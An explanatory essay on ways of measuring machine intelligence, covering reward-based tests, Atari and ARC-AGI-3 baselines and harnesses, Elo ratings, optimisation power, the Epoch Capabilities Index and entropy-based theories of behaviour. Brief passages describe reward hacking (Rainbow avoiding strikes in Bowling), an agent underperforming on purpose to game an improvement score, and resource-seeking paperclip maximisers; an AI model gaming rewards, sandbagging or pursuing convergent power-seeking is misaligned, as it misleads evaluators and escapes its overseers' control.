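The researchers wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the results failed to represent the real difference between it and people. Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best. They had also simplified the test considerably. It didn't adapt to the player or take speed into account, and Good and Evil repeated their movements without reacting to anything.

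But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected a deeper fault in the choice of environments. If simple environments get most of the weight, the test consists almost entirely of short patterns, and an agent has little chance to use what it learned earlier or to deal with other agents that respond to it. They wanted future tests to include more environments where knowledge accumulates and social skills matter. They doubted that longer patterns would help, because people already found the hardest ones very difficult and Q-learning would benefit from the extra steps.

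Legg and Veness offered a similar explanation, that algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. The researchers treated the tie as evidence against the test's construct validity, whereas a strict operationalist would have to accept it as a fact about intelligence. Their reasoning seems right insofar as people can do many things that this program can't, but it also means that they had not found an independent way to compare people and machines.

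Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test also could not place people and machines on one scale, although it ranked people sensibly. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences of measured complexity. The sequence *a, d, g, j*, for example, has a complexity of 9, and the answer is *m*. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test, but a program that is only a collection of tricks for IQ questions could also do well on the C-test.

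### Agents that want something else

Every version of this measure assumes that the agent is trying to collect the reward. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might design factories, negotiate for steel and outwit its competitors while ignoring the reward that the tester offers. It might then score no better than an agent acting at random, but this would not show that it was stupid, because the test measures success at a goal the machine does not have.

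Legg and Hutter recognised a milder form of this problem. When a tester communicates a goal only through rewards, a low score may mean that the agent couldn't do the task or that it hadn't worked out what the task was. They chose rewards anyway because the alternatives are worse for an agent that can't understand instructions. A tester could also reward an agent with something it already wants, but often nobody knows what that is.

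One alternative is to measure how well an agent achieves subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal, such as acquiring energy. AI researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. Two machines, one trying to make as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples, would both benefit from harnessing the energy of stars, and would behave alike until they started manufacturing. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such subgoals across a range of situations, so a single piece of bad luck doesn't count against it. Its score falls if it regularly wastes effort, for instance by digging a ditch and filling it in again for no purpose.

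This is a rough definition rather than a formula. A tester would have to decide which subgoals to include and how to weigh, say, energy against knowledge. They would also have to choose a range of situations, which raises the problem of the reference machine again. All agents would need to start with the same resources, or the score would partly measure their initial wealth.

The proposal also fits some tasks better than others. An agent that answers a single mathematics question has no opportunity to gather resources, however hard the question is. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the achievements people care about most, such as inventing a new technology, take many steps.

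An agent's final goal would still affect its score. A very impatient agent would not build up resources, and an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would have no use for them, however cleverly it pursued that aim. A brilliant mathematician who wants only a quiet room and a pencil would score below an ambitious but less able businessman. Scoring useful subgoals would correct the unfairness to the paperclip maker, but it would favour agents whose goals require a lot of resources.

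## Scoring wins in games against a baseline

A game comes with a goal and a way of keeping score, so a tester doesn't have to invent either. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over all environments, but *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) argues that a version restricted to games would be practical and still test a wide range of abilities.

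Game designers want beginners to make some progress and experts to have something left to learn, so scores distinguish among weak players as well as among strong ones. Computers can also run many games far faster than people play them. In one competition, a version of *Super Mario Bros* ran a couple of hundred games a second. Different games also need different abilities. A chess player sees the whole board, while a *Battleships* player has to guess where the hidden ships are and remember earlier shots.

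A high score in a single game is weak evidence of intelligence. Researchers once expected serious progress in chess to produce methods for solving real-world problems. Deep Blue then beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a search algorithm and a large database, and most commentators concluded that chess didn't require intelligence.

A tester needs a sample of games and a reference player, or baseline, for each game. All the players need comparable practice, time and tools. The tester then converts the points from each game to a common scale and combines the results. Each of these choices can change which player ranks higher.

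### Drawing a sample of games

If testers pick the games by hand, they may favour the systems they already know. Schaul and colleagues suggest writing games in a game description language, which a computer can turn into something playable, and drawing descriptions at random, with shorter ones more likely. Like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, they count a game's running time towards its complexity, and they also count the opponent's program if the game needs one.

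The choice of language for describing games matters in the same way as the choice of reference machine. A language from Stanford University can describe a great many games but takes two pages to define noughts and crosses. Another language, Ludi, covers only certain board games and defines it in six lines. If each extra bit halves a game's chance of selection, noughts and crosses will hardly ever come up in the Stanford language but might in Ludi.

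Many random games will be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues argue that these games don't affect the ranking, because every competent agent wins the trivial ones and every agent loses the impossible ones. But they do bring the agents' scores closer together. If 90 games out of 100 are trivial or impossible, an agent that wins nine of the other ten scores only six percentage points higher than one that wins three.

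### Which human counts as 100%?

A thousand points may be a poor score in one game and a record in another. Researchers usually convert points to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a chosen human reference is 100%:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Suppose that random play scores 100 points in some game, a typical human scores 1,100, the world record is 51,100, and the agent scores 6,100. The agent's normalised score is

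against the typical human: 6,000 / 1,000 = 600%

against the record: 6,000 / 51,000 = 12%

For the same game, one tester could report that the agent is six times as good as a person, and another that it has covered an eighth of the distance to the best human play.

Programs that learn to play Atari console games also look much weaker when compared with a stronger human baseline. Most studies used a human reference that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, considered it closer to a beginner's level and replaced it with world records. On the usual scale, where the 2015 reference is 100%, a leading program called Rainbow had a median score of about 200%, which looks superhuman, but the median world record is 4,400%. Measured against the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the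 record in only two of 58 games.

A later program, Agent57, beat the usual human reference in all 57 games of a standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected to the word "superhuman", again because the reference was far below the best human players. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the number of games in which an agent matches or beats the world record. The choice of reference is just as important for newer programs.

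World records also have a drawback, because each record holder may have specialised in one game for years and no single person holds them all. An agent that falls short of the records might therefore still play the whole set better than anyone alive. If the tester has scores from a large sample of people, the share of them that the agent beats is easier to interpret than either percentage.

### Practice, time and tools

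Rainbow trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is more than 900 hours of play, while DeepMind's human tester had practised each game for about two hours. Their scores show which of them played better when tested, but not which learns faster.

Schaul and colleagues would give every agent the same total time and let it divide that time between a practice phase and a scored phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back to practice. Scoring all the attempts would punish an agent for experimenting early on. Scoring its improvement would be worse, because an agent could play badly on purpose at first and then play normally. With a separate practice phase, a program that reasons well but doesn't learn can skip straight to the scored games, while one that learns by trial and error can practice for most of its time.

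The time limit on each game also affects the result. In the Atari game *Atlantis*, a good agent never loses, so its score is six times higher with a limit of 30 minutes than with one of five. Several programs reached the time limit in such games and got almost identical scores, so researchers could not tell which was better. People set the world records over several hours of play and could not have reached them in half an hour, so a short limit puts an agent at a disadvantage. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow beat three records instead of one. They still ended a game if the agent went five minutes without a reward, because a bug in the software made some games hang forever.

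Small test settings can affect scores as much as better algorithms. The Atari software always responds to the same actions in the same way, so an agent can memorize a winning sequence without looking at the screen. To prevent this, testers can make the software randomly ignore a quarter of the agent's choices and repeat its previous action. Toromanoff and colleagues did this, stopped telling the agent when it lost a life, and let it use all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the record to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between Rainbow and DQN, the program Rainbow was meant to improve on.

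An agent may also be trained on a reward that differs from the game's score. Rainbow's developers limited every reward in training to between −1 and 1 so that one setting would suit all games. In *Bowling*, a series of strikes then earned no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which earned it a high training reward but a low game score.

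### Mean or median?

Suppose an agent scores 600%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the human reference in five games. Its median is 60%, but its mean is 160% because one large win outweighs four losses to the human. Rainbow's mean on the usual Atari scale was about 800%, four times its median.

Toromanoff and colleagues consider the median more informative for this reason, but it ignores how bad the worst results are. If the two lowest scores in the example fell to zero, the median would still be 60%, even though the agent could no longer play those two games.

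A tester can avoid both problems by capping each score at 100% before taking the mean. The mean in the example is then 60%, and it falls to 48% if the two weakest scores drop to zero. The cap hides how far an agent exceeds the reference, so it suits a test of all-round competence better than a search for the strongest player. Some kind of cap is unavoidable for agents that never lose, since their scores would grow for as long as the game ran. Toromanoff and colleagues counted such games as 200% of the record.

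### Elo ratings

In two-player games, agents can play one another and the tester needs no human reference. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual way of turning the results into ratings, originally for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result, so beating a weaker opponent adds little. If the maximum change is 20 points, a player rated 1,600 gains 4.8 points for beating someone rated 1,400 and loses 15.2 for losing to them.

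People can join the pool of players, which puts them on the same scale as the machines. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. So ratings from two pools that have never played each other can't be compared.

A single number also can't represent every pattern of results. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with about the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match each time. Ratings don't carry over from one game to another either. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so even a brilliant player's rating can't be far above a careful child's, whereas chess ratings can differ by more than a thousand points. Schaul and colleagues think relative ratings may describe an agent more fully than a single absolute score, but less objectively.

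### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) compares an agent with chance instead of with other players. The tester ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. If p is that share, the agent's optimisation power is

−log₂ p

An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, and one as good as the best 1 in a million counts as about 20.

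A driver who has to visit ten addresses and return to the depot can choose from 3,628,800 orders. If about 3,500 of them are at least as short as the driver's route, the driver has achieved 10 bits. The shortest route would normally count as 20.8 bits, because two orders produce it, one in each direction.

The measure applies to any task in which the tester knows the agent's preferences and can say what would happen by chance. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the score depends on what the tester counts as chance, just as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. For example, if the tester decides that random drivers might also visit some addresses twice, there are many more bad routes, and the same good route is worth more bits.

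Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out that the number of bits doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent made. A program that tries a million random routes and keeps the best will usually get about 20 bits, with no insight into the problem. Wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By that definition, an intelligent agent has to do well in many areas without wasting resources, and the formula doesn't measure breadth or efficiency.

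If the tester doesn't know what an agent wants, Yudkowsky suggests inferring its preferences from some of its behaviour and using them to predict the rest. The inference is worth making only if describing the agent's goal and power shortens the total description of what happens, so compression helps decide when it makes sense to measure goal achievement. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any account of what the coin wants.

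### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A formula much like Elo's can compare systems that never play one another, with tests taking the place of opponents. Epoch AI uses one for its Capabilities Index, following a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability:

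expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

An easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 120 and a hard one a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should then score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 95% and 50%. In practice, Epoch AI has only the scores and uses a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

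Models can be placed on one scale even if they don't all take the same tests. No single test can directly compare today's best models with those of 2022, because today's models get nearly everything right on the 2022 benchmarks and the 2022 models would get almost nothing right on today's. Models from the years between did reasonably well on both sets of benchmarks, so their scores link the two ends of the scale.

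Epoch AI set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In its brief of November 11, 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17 it reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best models are further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, it would be meaningless to say that a model with 174 points is 16% more intelligent than one with 150.

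Because the index uses results from finished systems, it can distinguish models with equal pretraining loss but unequal task scores. It assumes that one number can summarise a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else may get the same score as one that is fairly good all round. The score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) covers a version that OpenAI calculates for itself, and Anthropic has another, so figures from different versions aren't interchangeable.

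### When practice buys the skill

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe published a program of about 960 lines that could take IQ tests. It had ready-made methods for common kinds of question, and on a range of tests it scored about as well as an average person. It couldn't do anything else. The program is an example of the bundle of tricks that Legg and Hutter worried about, and its scores mostly reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

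The AI researcher François Chollet turned this into a general objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer who knows the task can give a system almost any level of skill at it, either by building in their own knowledge or by training it on more data. A high score may therefore show only how much knowledge and data the developer supplied.

Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, the idea is roughly

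intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. Suppose one program reaches a certain chess rating after 1,000 practice games and another needs 10 million. Their Elo ratings are the same, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that its developers didn't build in more knowledge of chess. His full definition measures all these quantities by the lengths of programs, in the manner of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

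Chollet's objection matters when someone treats a score as evidence of what a system could do on a task its developers hadn't prepared for. A customer who wants a chess coach has no reason to care how many games the system needed for training. The objection also applies to people, who bring years of experience to any test. Chollet proposes puzzles that need only the basic knowledge everyone acquires very early in life, so that prior experience gives nobody an advantage.

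In each puzzle of François Chollet's first set, later known as ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. Every puzzle was different, which ruled out memorising the answers, and the official test puzzles were secret. These precautions weren't enough, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions.

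The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes this has happened, whether on purpose or not. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle made of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The test does use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the second set, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

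### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, 25 of which are public. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by experiment. The early levels are easy, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier.

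The designers allowed only ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also used compression to check that the games were different enough from each other. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

They also checked that players could rarely win by luck. Random play completes the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts, so completing it takes about 8.5 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. The foundation tolerated some lucky wins on opening levels, but otherwise allowed random play to win at most once in 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to 13.3 bits.

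To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game once, for no more than 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

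The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent's credit for a level is

(baseline actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, since only actions in the game count. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total.

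Suppose an agent equals the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

Very efficient play on the early levels can't make up for failing the last ones, because an agent that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10/15.

Most people would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up and squaring penalises those who finished slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

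When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on the private games, with 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. To save money, the foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. This had little effect on scores, because a model that needed more actions than that would have earned at most 4% for the level.

### One model, two scores

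By November the best score was 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew too long, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

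The Decoder reports the foundation's reply that a single setup, without any company's special settings, keeps the comparison between models fair. In September the foundation tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
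| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model kept its memory, it solved nearly everything, even at the lowest effort setting. On the standard harness, its score depended heavily on effort, and it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself when it can't keep its reasoning.

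The human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapted harness gives a fairer comparison with people. On that harness, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, although it disadvantages models whose training relied on keeping their reasoning.

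Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. People widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, but the higher figure came from the adapted harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two models released a few months apart.

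A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. In one variant of a game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. If a harness provides only memory, it should help with games that its designers have never seen. A tester can check this by keeping some games secret until the harness is finished.

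The foundation's annual competition allows entrants to build systems specially for the test. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. The model didn't train on the test games. It tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single one, so the score reflects the engineer's skill as well as the model's.

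Once they understand how a game works, leading models usually play about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected them to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. People would rank first if the score counted dollars instead of actions. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 games used for commercial models cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

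Counting actions also leaves out everything a model learned before the test began. Two models that make the same moves get the same score, even if one trained on thousands of similar games and the other never saw one. By Chollet's definition, the second is more intelligent. Keeping most of the games secret makes them harder to prepare for, but a developer can still generate imitations to train on, as seems to have happened with the earlier puzzles. Without knowing a model's training data, an outsider can't tell how much of a perfect score comes from learning during the game and how much from practice beforehand.

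## Maximising the discounted entropy of future actions

Rewards and games measure an agent against a goal that the tester chose, which is unfair to an agent that wants something else. Measuring an agent's future options doesn't require the tester to choose a goal. People who don't know what they will want in ten years still look after their health, save money and avoid commitments they can't get out of, because doing so makes almost any later aim easier to achieve.

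Keeping options open is hard to define exactly. Researchers have proposed several formulas, and agents behave quite differently depending on which one they follow.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules can crumple in far more ways than they can lie straight. Heat jostles them at random, so they usually end up crumpled, and physicists call the resulting pull an entropic force. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) applies this reasoning to the future paths that a system could follow from its present state, rather than to the shapes it could take now.

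If p is the probability of a path that starts from state x and lasts for a time τ, the causal path entropy of x is

S(x, τ) = −k Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all such paths and k is a constant that sets the units. The paper uses an integral instead of a sum, because its paths are continuous. The force on the system is

F = T × (rate at which S increases as x changes)

so it pushes the system in whichever direction makes its possible futures more varied. The number T sets the strength of the push.

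This formula has a fixed horizon instead of a discount factor, so every path lasts exactly τ and nothing after that counts. If the horizon is ten seconds, a trap that closes after eleven seconds has no effect on the force, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 per second would still give events eleven seconds away 31% of the weight of present ones.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple mechanical systems. In the first, it pushed a particle to the middle of a box, the point farthest from the walls. In the second, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. They argue that a cart needs little energy to move an upright pole to any other angle, so more futures are open from that position than from any other.

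The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In one, a large disc stood for an animal, and a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc freed the stuck disc by knocking another small disc into the tube, then pushed the freed disc around. In the other, two discs in separate compartments had to pull both ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach. They lined up with each other and pulled together, although the force acted on each of them independently.

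The force produced such behaviour only when it was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon τ was long enough. For the cart and pole, τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer concluded that they might have found a general physical model of adaptive behaviour. Their earlier conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, had made the link to intelligence explicit. Their claim implies that intelligent systems should tend to keep the entropy of their future paths high, though they did not propose this entropy as a test score.

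Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), in the *New Yorker* article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, objected that language, chess and stock trading depend on different principles, so no single rule is likely to explain them all. They compared the claim to promising "a television set that walks your dog". The science writer Philip Ball at first defended the research. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), he still called the paper interesting and sober, but concluded that the critics had mainly been objecting to the broader claims in a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica.

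Ball had also noted that the researchers imposed the force on the particles, and that nothing in ordinary physics would make a disc behave this way. To calculate the force, a computer has to work out where each small push could lead over the whole horizon. The planning happens in that calculation, and the disc only moves as the resulting force pushes it. The simulations therefore support the claim that looking ahead for varied futures can solve simple puzzles more strongly than the claim that intelligence arises from a simple physical process.

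### Kappen's objection

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that the formula can't explain the simulated behaviour, because the force it describes is zero. He divides time into short steps. At each step the system moves as its dynamics dictate and also receives a random kick. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of the uncertainty that each kick adds. For a kick in one dimension with a bell-shaped distribution of variance ν, this is

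s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

The system's position doesn't appear in this expression. If the kicks are equally large everywhere, a hundred steps add 100 × s from any starting point. The entropy is then the same for every state, so it doesn't increase in any direction and there is no force.

Path entropy depends on how many paths there are and how likely each is, not on how much they differ from one another. Someone who tosses a coin before each of ten steps to decide whether to go left or right has 1,024 equally likely paths. That is 10 bits of entropy, whether they start in the middle of a field or near one side of it. Likewise, random kicks to an upright pole lead to futures that look more varied than those of a hanging pole, but there are no more of them.

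The particles in the 2013 simulations bounced off the walls. Kappen points out that a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that carries straight on, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. Walls could change the entropy if they absorbed whatever hit them, because some paths would then end early.

Making the steps infinitely short doesn't fix the formula either, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. Measuring entropy relative to a reference process can avoid this, and the result can depend on the starting state. However, the 2013 paper doesn't specify a reference process.

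Kappen allows one possible exception. The force may not vanish if the calculation includes only some of the moving parts, because the entropy of a path then no longer splits into a separate term for each step. This might explain the tool and string puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. A later study suggests one way a simulation could produce a force even if the formula doesn't. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, simulated up to 800 discs that each followed a causal entropic force. They estimated the probability of each path from how widely the points on it were scattered, instead of calculating it directly. This estimate does depend on the starting position, because a nearby obstacle keeps paths short. As the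 discs looked further ahead, they formed chains, then a labyrinth and finally a pattern of cells.

If the original software made a similar substitution, it steered its discs towards futures that spread over a lot of space. That is a sensible aim, but it differs from maximising path entropy, so by Bridgman's rule it needs a separate name.

The objection also depends on the noise being the same everywhere. When people have many options in some situations and few in others, path entropy depends on the starting point. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses it to describe how many futures remain open to someone near a poverty trap. The paper calls the original claim about intelligent agents controversial and avoids making such a claim.

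### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) also assume that the number of available actions can differ from place to place in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to generate as much variety as possible over the long run, and call this the maximum occupancy principle. Food, money and safety matter to such an agent only because they let it keep acting.

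For an agent that starts in state s, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

V(s) = Σ γᵗ [α H(action at step t) + β H(next state at step t)]

where the sum runs over all future steps and H is entropy. The first term measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is, given its situation. The second measures how unpredictable the result is once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and only their ratio affects the best policy. With α = 1 and β = 0, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use in most of their simulations, V is the discounted action entropy.

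An agent can't maximise this sum just by acting at random. If it starves, the only action it has left is staying where it is, and it adds nothing more to the sum. It therefore sometimes has to act predictably to keep a choice of actions later.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from a few conditions. Suppose that taking a step of probability p earns an amount C(p), which they call the occupancy gain. They require C to fall as p rises, so that rarer steps earn more, and to change smoothly. They also require the average gain from a two-step path to equal the sum of the average gains from its steps. They prove that only one kind of function meets these conditions:

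C(p) = −k ln p, with k > 0

The average of C over all possible steps is then entropy. The last condition, that a sequence earns the sum of what its steps earn, rules out most functions that meet the other conditions. For example, C(p) = 1 − p is smooth and rewards rare steps. But a fair coin toss would then earn 1/2, so two tosses should earn 1 in total, while a sequence of two tosses has probability 1/4 and earns only 3/4.

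The proof treats all steps alike, so it doesn't determine how quickly to discount the future. It doesn't determine the ratio of β to α either. Someone who accepts all the conditions still has to choose both numbers, and both affect what the agent does.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues offer the principle as a theory of behaviour, not a test of intelligence. They suggest in their discussion that occupying path space is "a major goal of intelligence", but they don't rank agents by how well the agents do this. Anyone who uses V as an intelligence score needs separate evidence that it measures intelligence.

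### Solving a world with three rooms

The value of a state depends on what the agent can do there and on the value of the states that it can reach next. An equation that expresses a state's value in this way is called a Bellman equation. When β = 0 and each action has a certain result, it is

V(s) = H(action in s) + γ × (average value of the next state)

The best policy and its value then have simple forms. If action a leads to a state of value V(a), the agent should choose it with a probability proportional to 2^(γV(a)), and

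V(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γV(a))

where the sum runs over the available actions and all values are in bits. Each extra bit of discounted future value therefore doubles the probability of an action.

Imagine an agent that can take three actions from its starting point. They lead to a hall, where it will have four actions at every step for ever; a corridor, where it will always have two; and a pit, where it can only stay put. It can never leave the room it enters. With γ = 0.9, the best policy in the hall is to choose evenly among the four actions, which earns 2 bits per step. The hall's value satisfies

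V = 2 + 0.9 V

so V = 20 bits. By the same reasoning, the corridor is worth 10 bits and the pit 0.

At the start, the hall gets a weight of 2^(0.9 × 20) = 2^18 = 262,144. The corridor gets 2^9 = 512 and the pit gets 2^0 = 1. The agent therefore enters the hall with probability

262,144 / (262,144 + 512 + 1) = 0.998

The table compares this with an agent that discounts the future more steeply.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
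|---|---|---|
| Value of the hall | 20 bits | 4 bits |
| Value of the corridor | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Value of the pit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Probability of entering the hall | 0.998 | 4/7 |
| Probability of entering the corridor | 0.002 | 2/7 |
| Probability of entering the pit | 0.000004 | 1/7 |
| Value of the start | 18.003 bits | 2.81 bits |

With γ = 0.5, the agent enters the pit one time in seven, even though its calculation accounts for the fact that it can never get out. Rarer choices carry more bits, so entering the pit, with probability 1/7, carries log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, which makes up for a future worth 0 bits. The hall choice carries only 0.81 bits but leads to a future worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits, and the corridor choice carries 1.81 bits and leads to a future worth 1 bit. All three totals are 2.81 bits. If one were higher, the agent could gain by choosing that action more often.

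A person who jumped into a pit one time in seven for the sake of variety would not seem intelligent. With γ = 0.9, the agent jumps about once in 263,000 attempts, which is easier to accept. The formula produces sensible behaviour in this world only if the agent gives enough weight to the future.

The entropy formula also matters. Many machine-learning methods score an agent's choices by how far they depart from even random choice. Without any other reward, the score is the entropy minus log₂ of the number of available actions. An even choice would then earn 2 − 2 = 0 bits in the hall and 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the corridor, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either room to the pit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best agent under this rule moves at random.

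In larger worlds, a computer can find the values by starting with a guess for every state and applying the equation repeatedly. For the hall, a first guess of 0 becomes 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, and approaches 20. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this method leads to the same values whatever the first guess, and that no policy does better than the one those values give.

### What occupancy agents do

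In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid divided into four rooms, each with food in one corner. It could move in eight directions or stay still, and each step used a unit of energy. The occupancy agent stored energy and then travelled through all four rooms, heading straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid, and one that received a reward for food spent most of its time near one source.

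A second grid contained a mouse, a cat that chased it, food and a shelter that the cat couldn't enter. The researchers controlled the mouse with the occupancy principle. It often teased the cat, led it around an obstacle and then ran to the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse that received a reward for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The occupancy mouse fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked getting caught when close to starving.

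The researchers also had the agent control a simulated cart and pole. The simulation ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. The occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side within these limits, behaviour the researchers describe as dancing. An agent rewarded for keeping the simulation going held the pole nearly upright.

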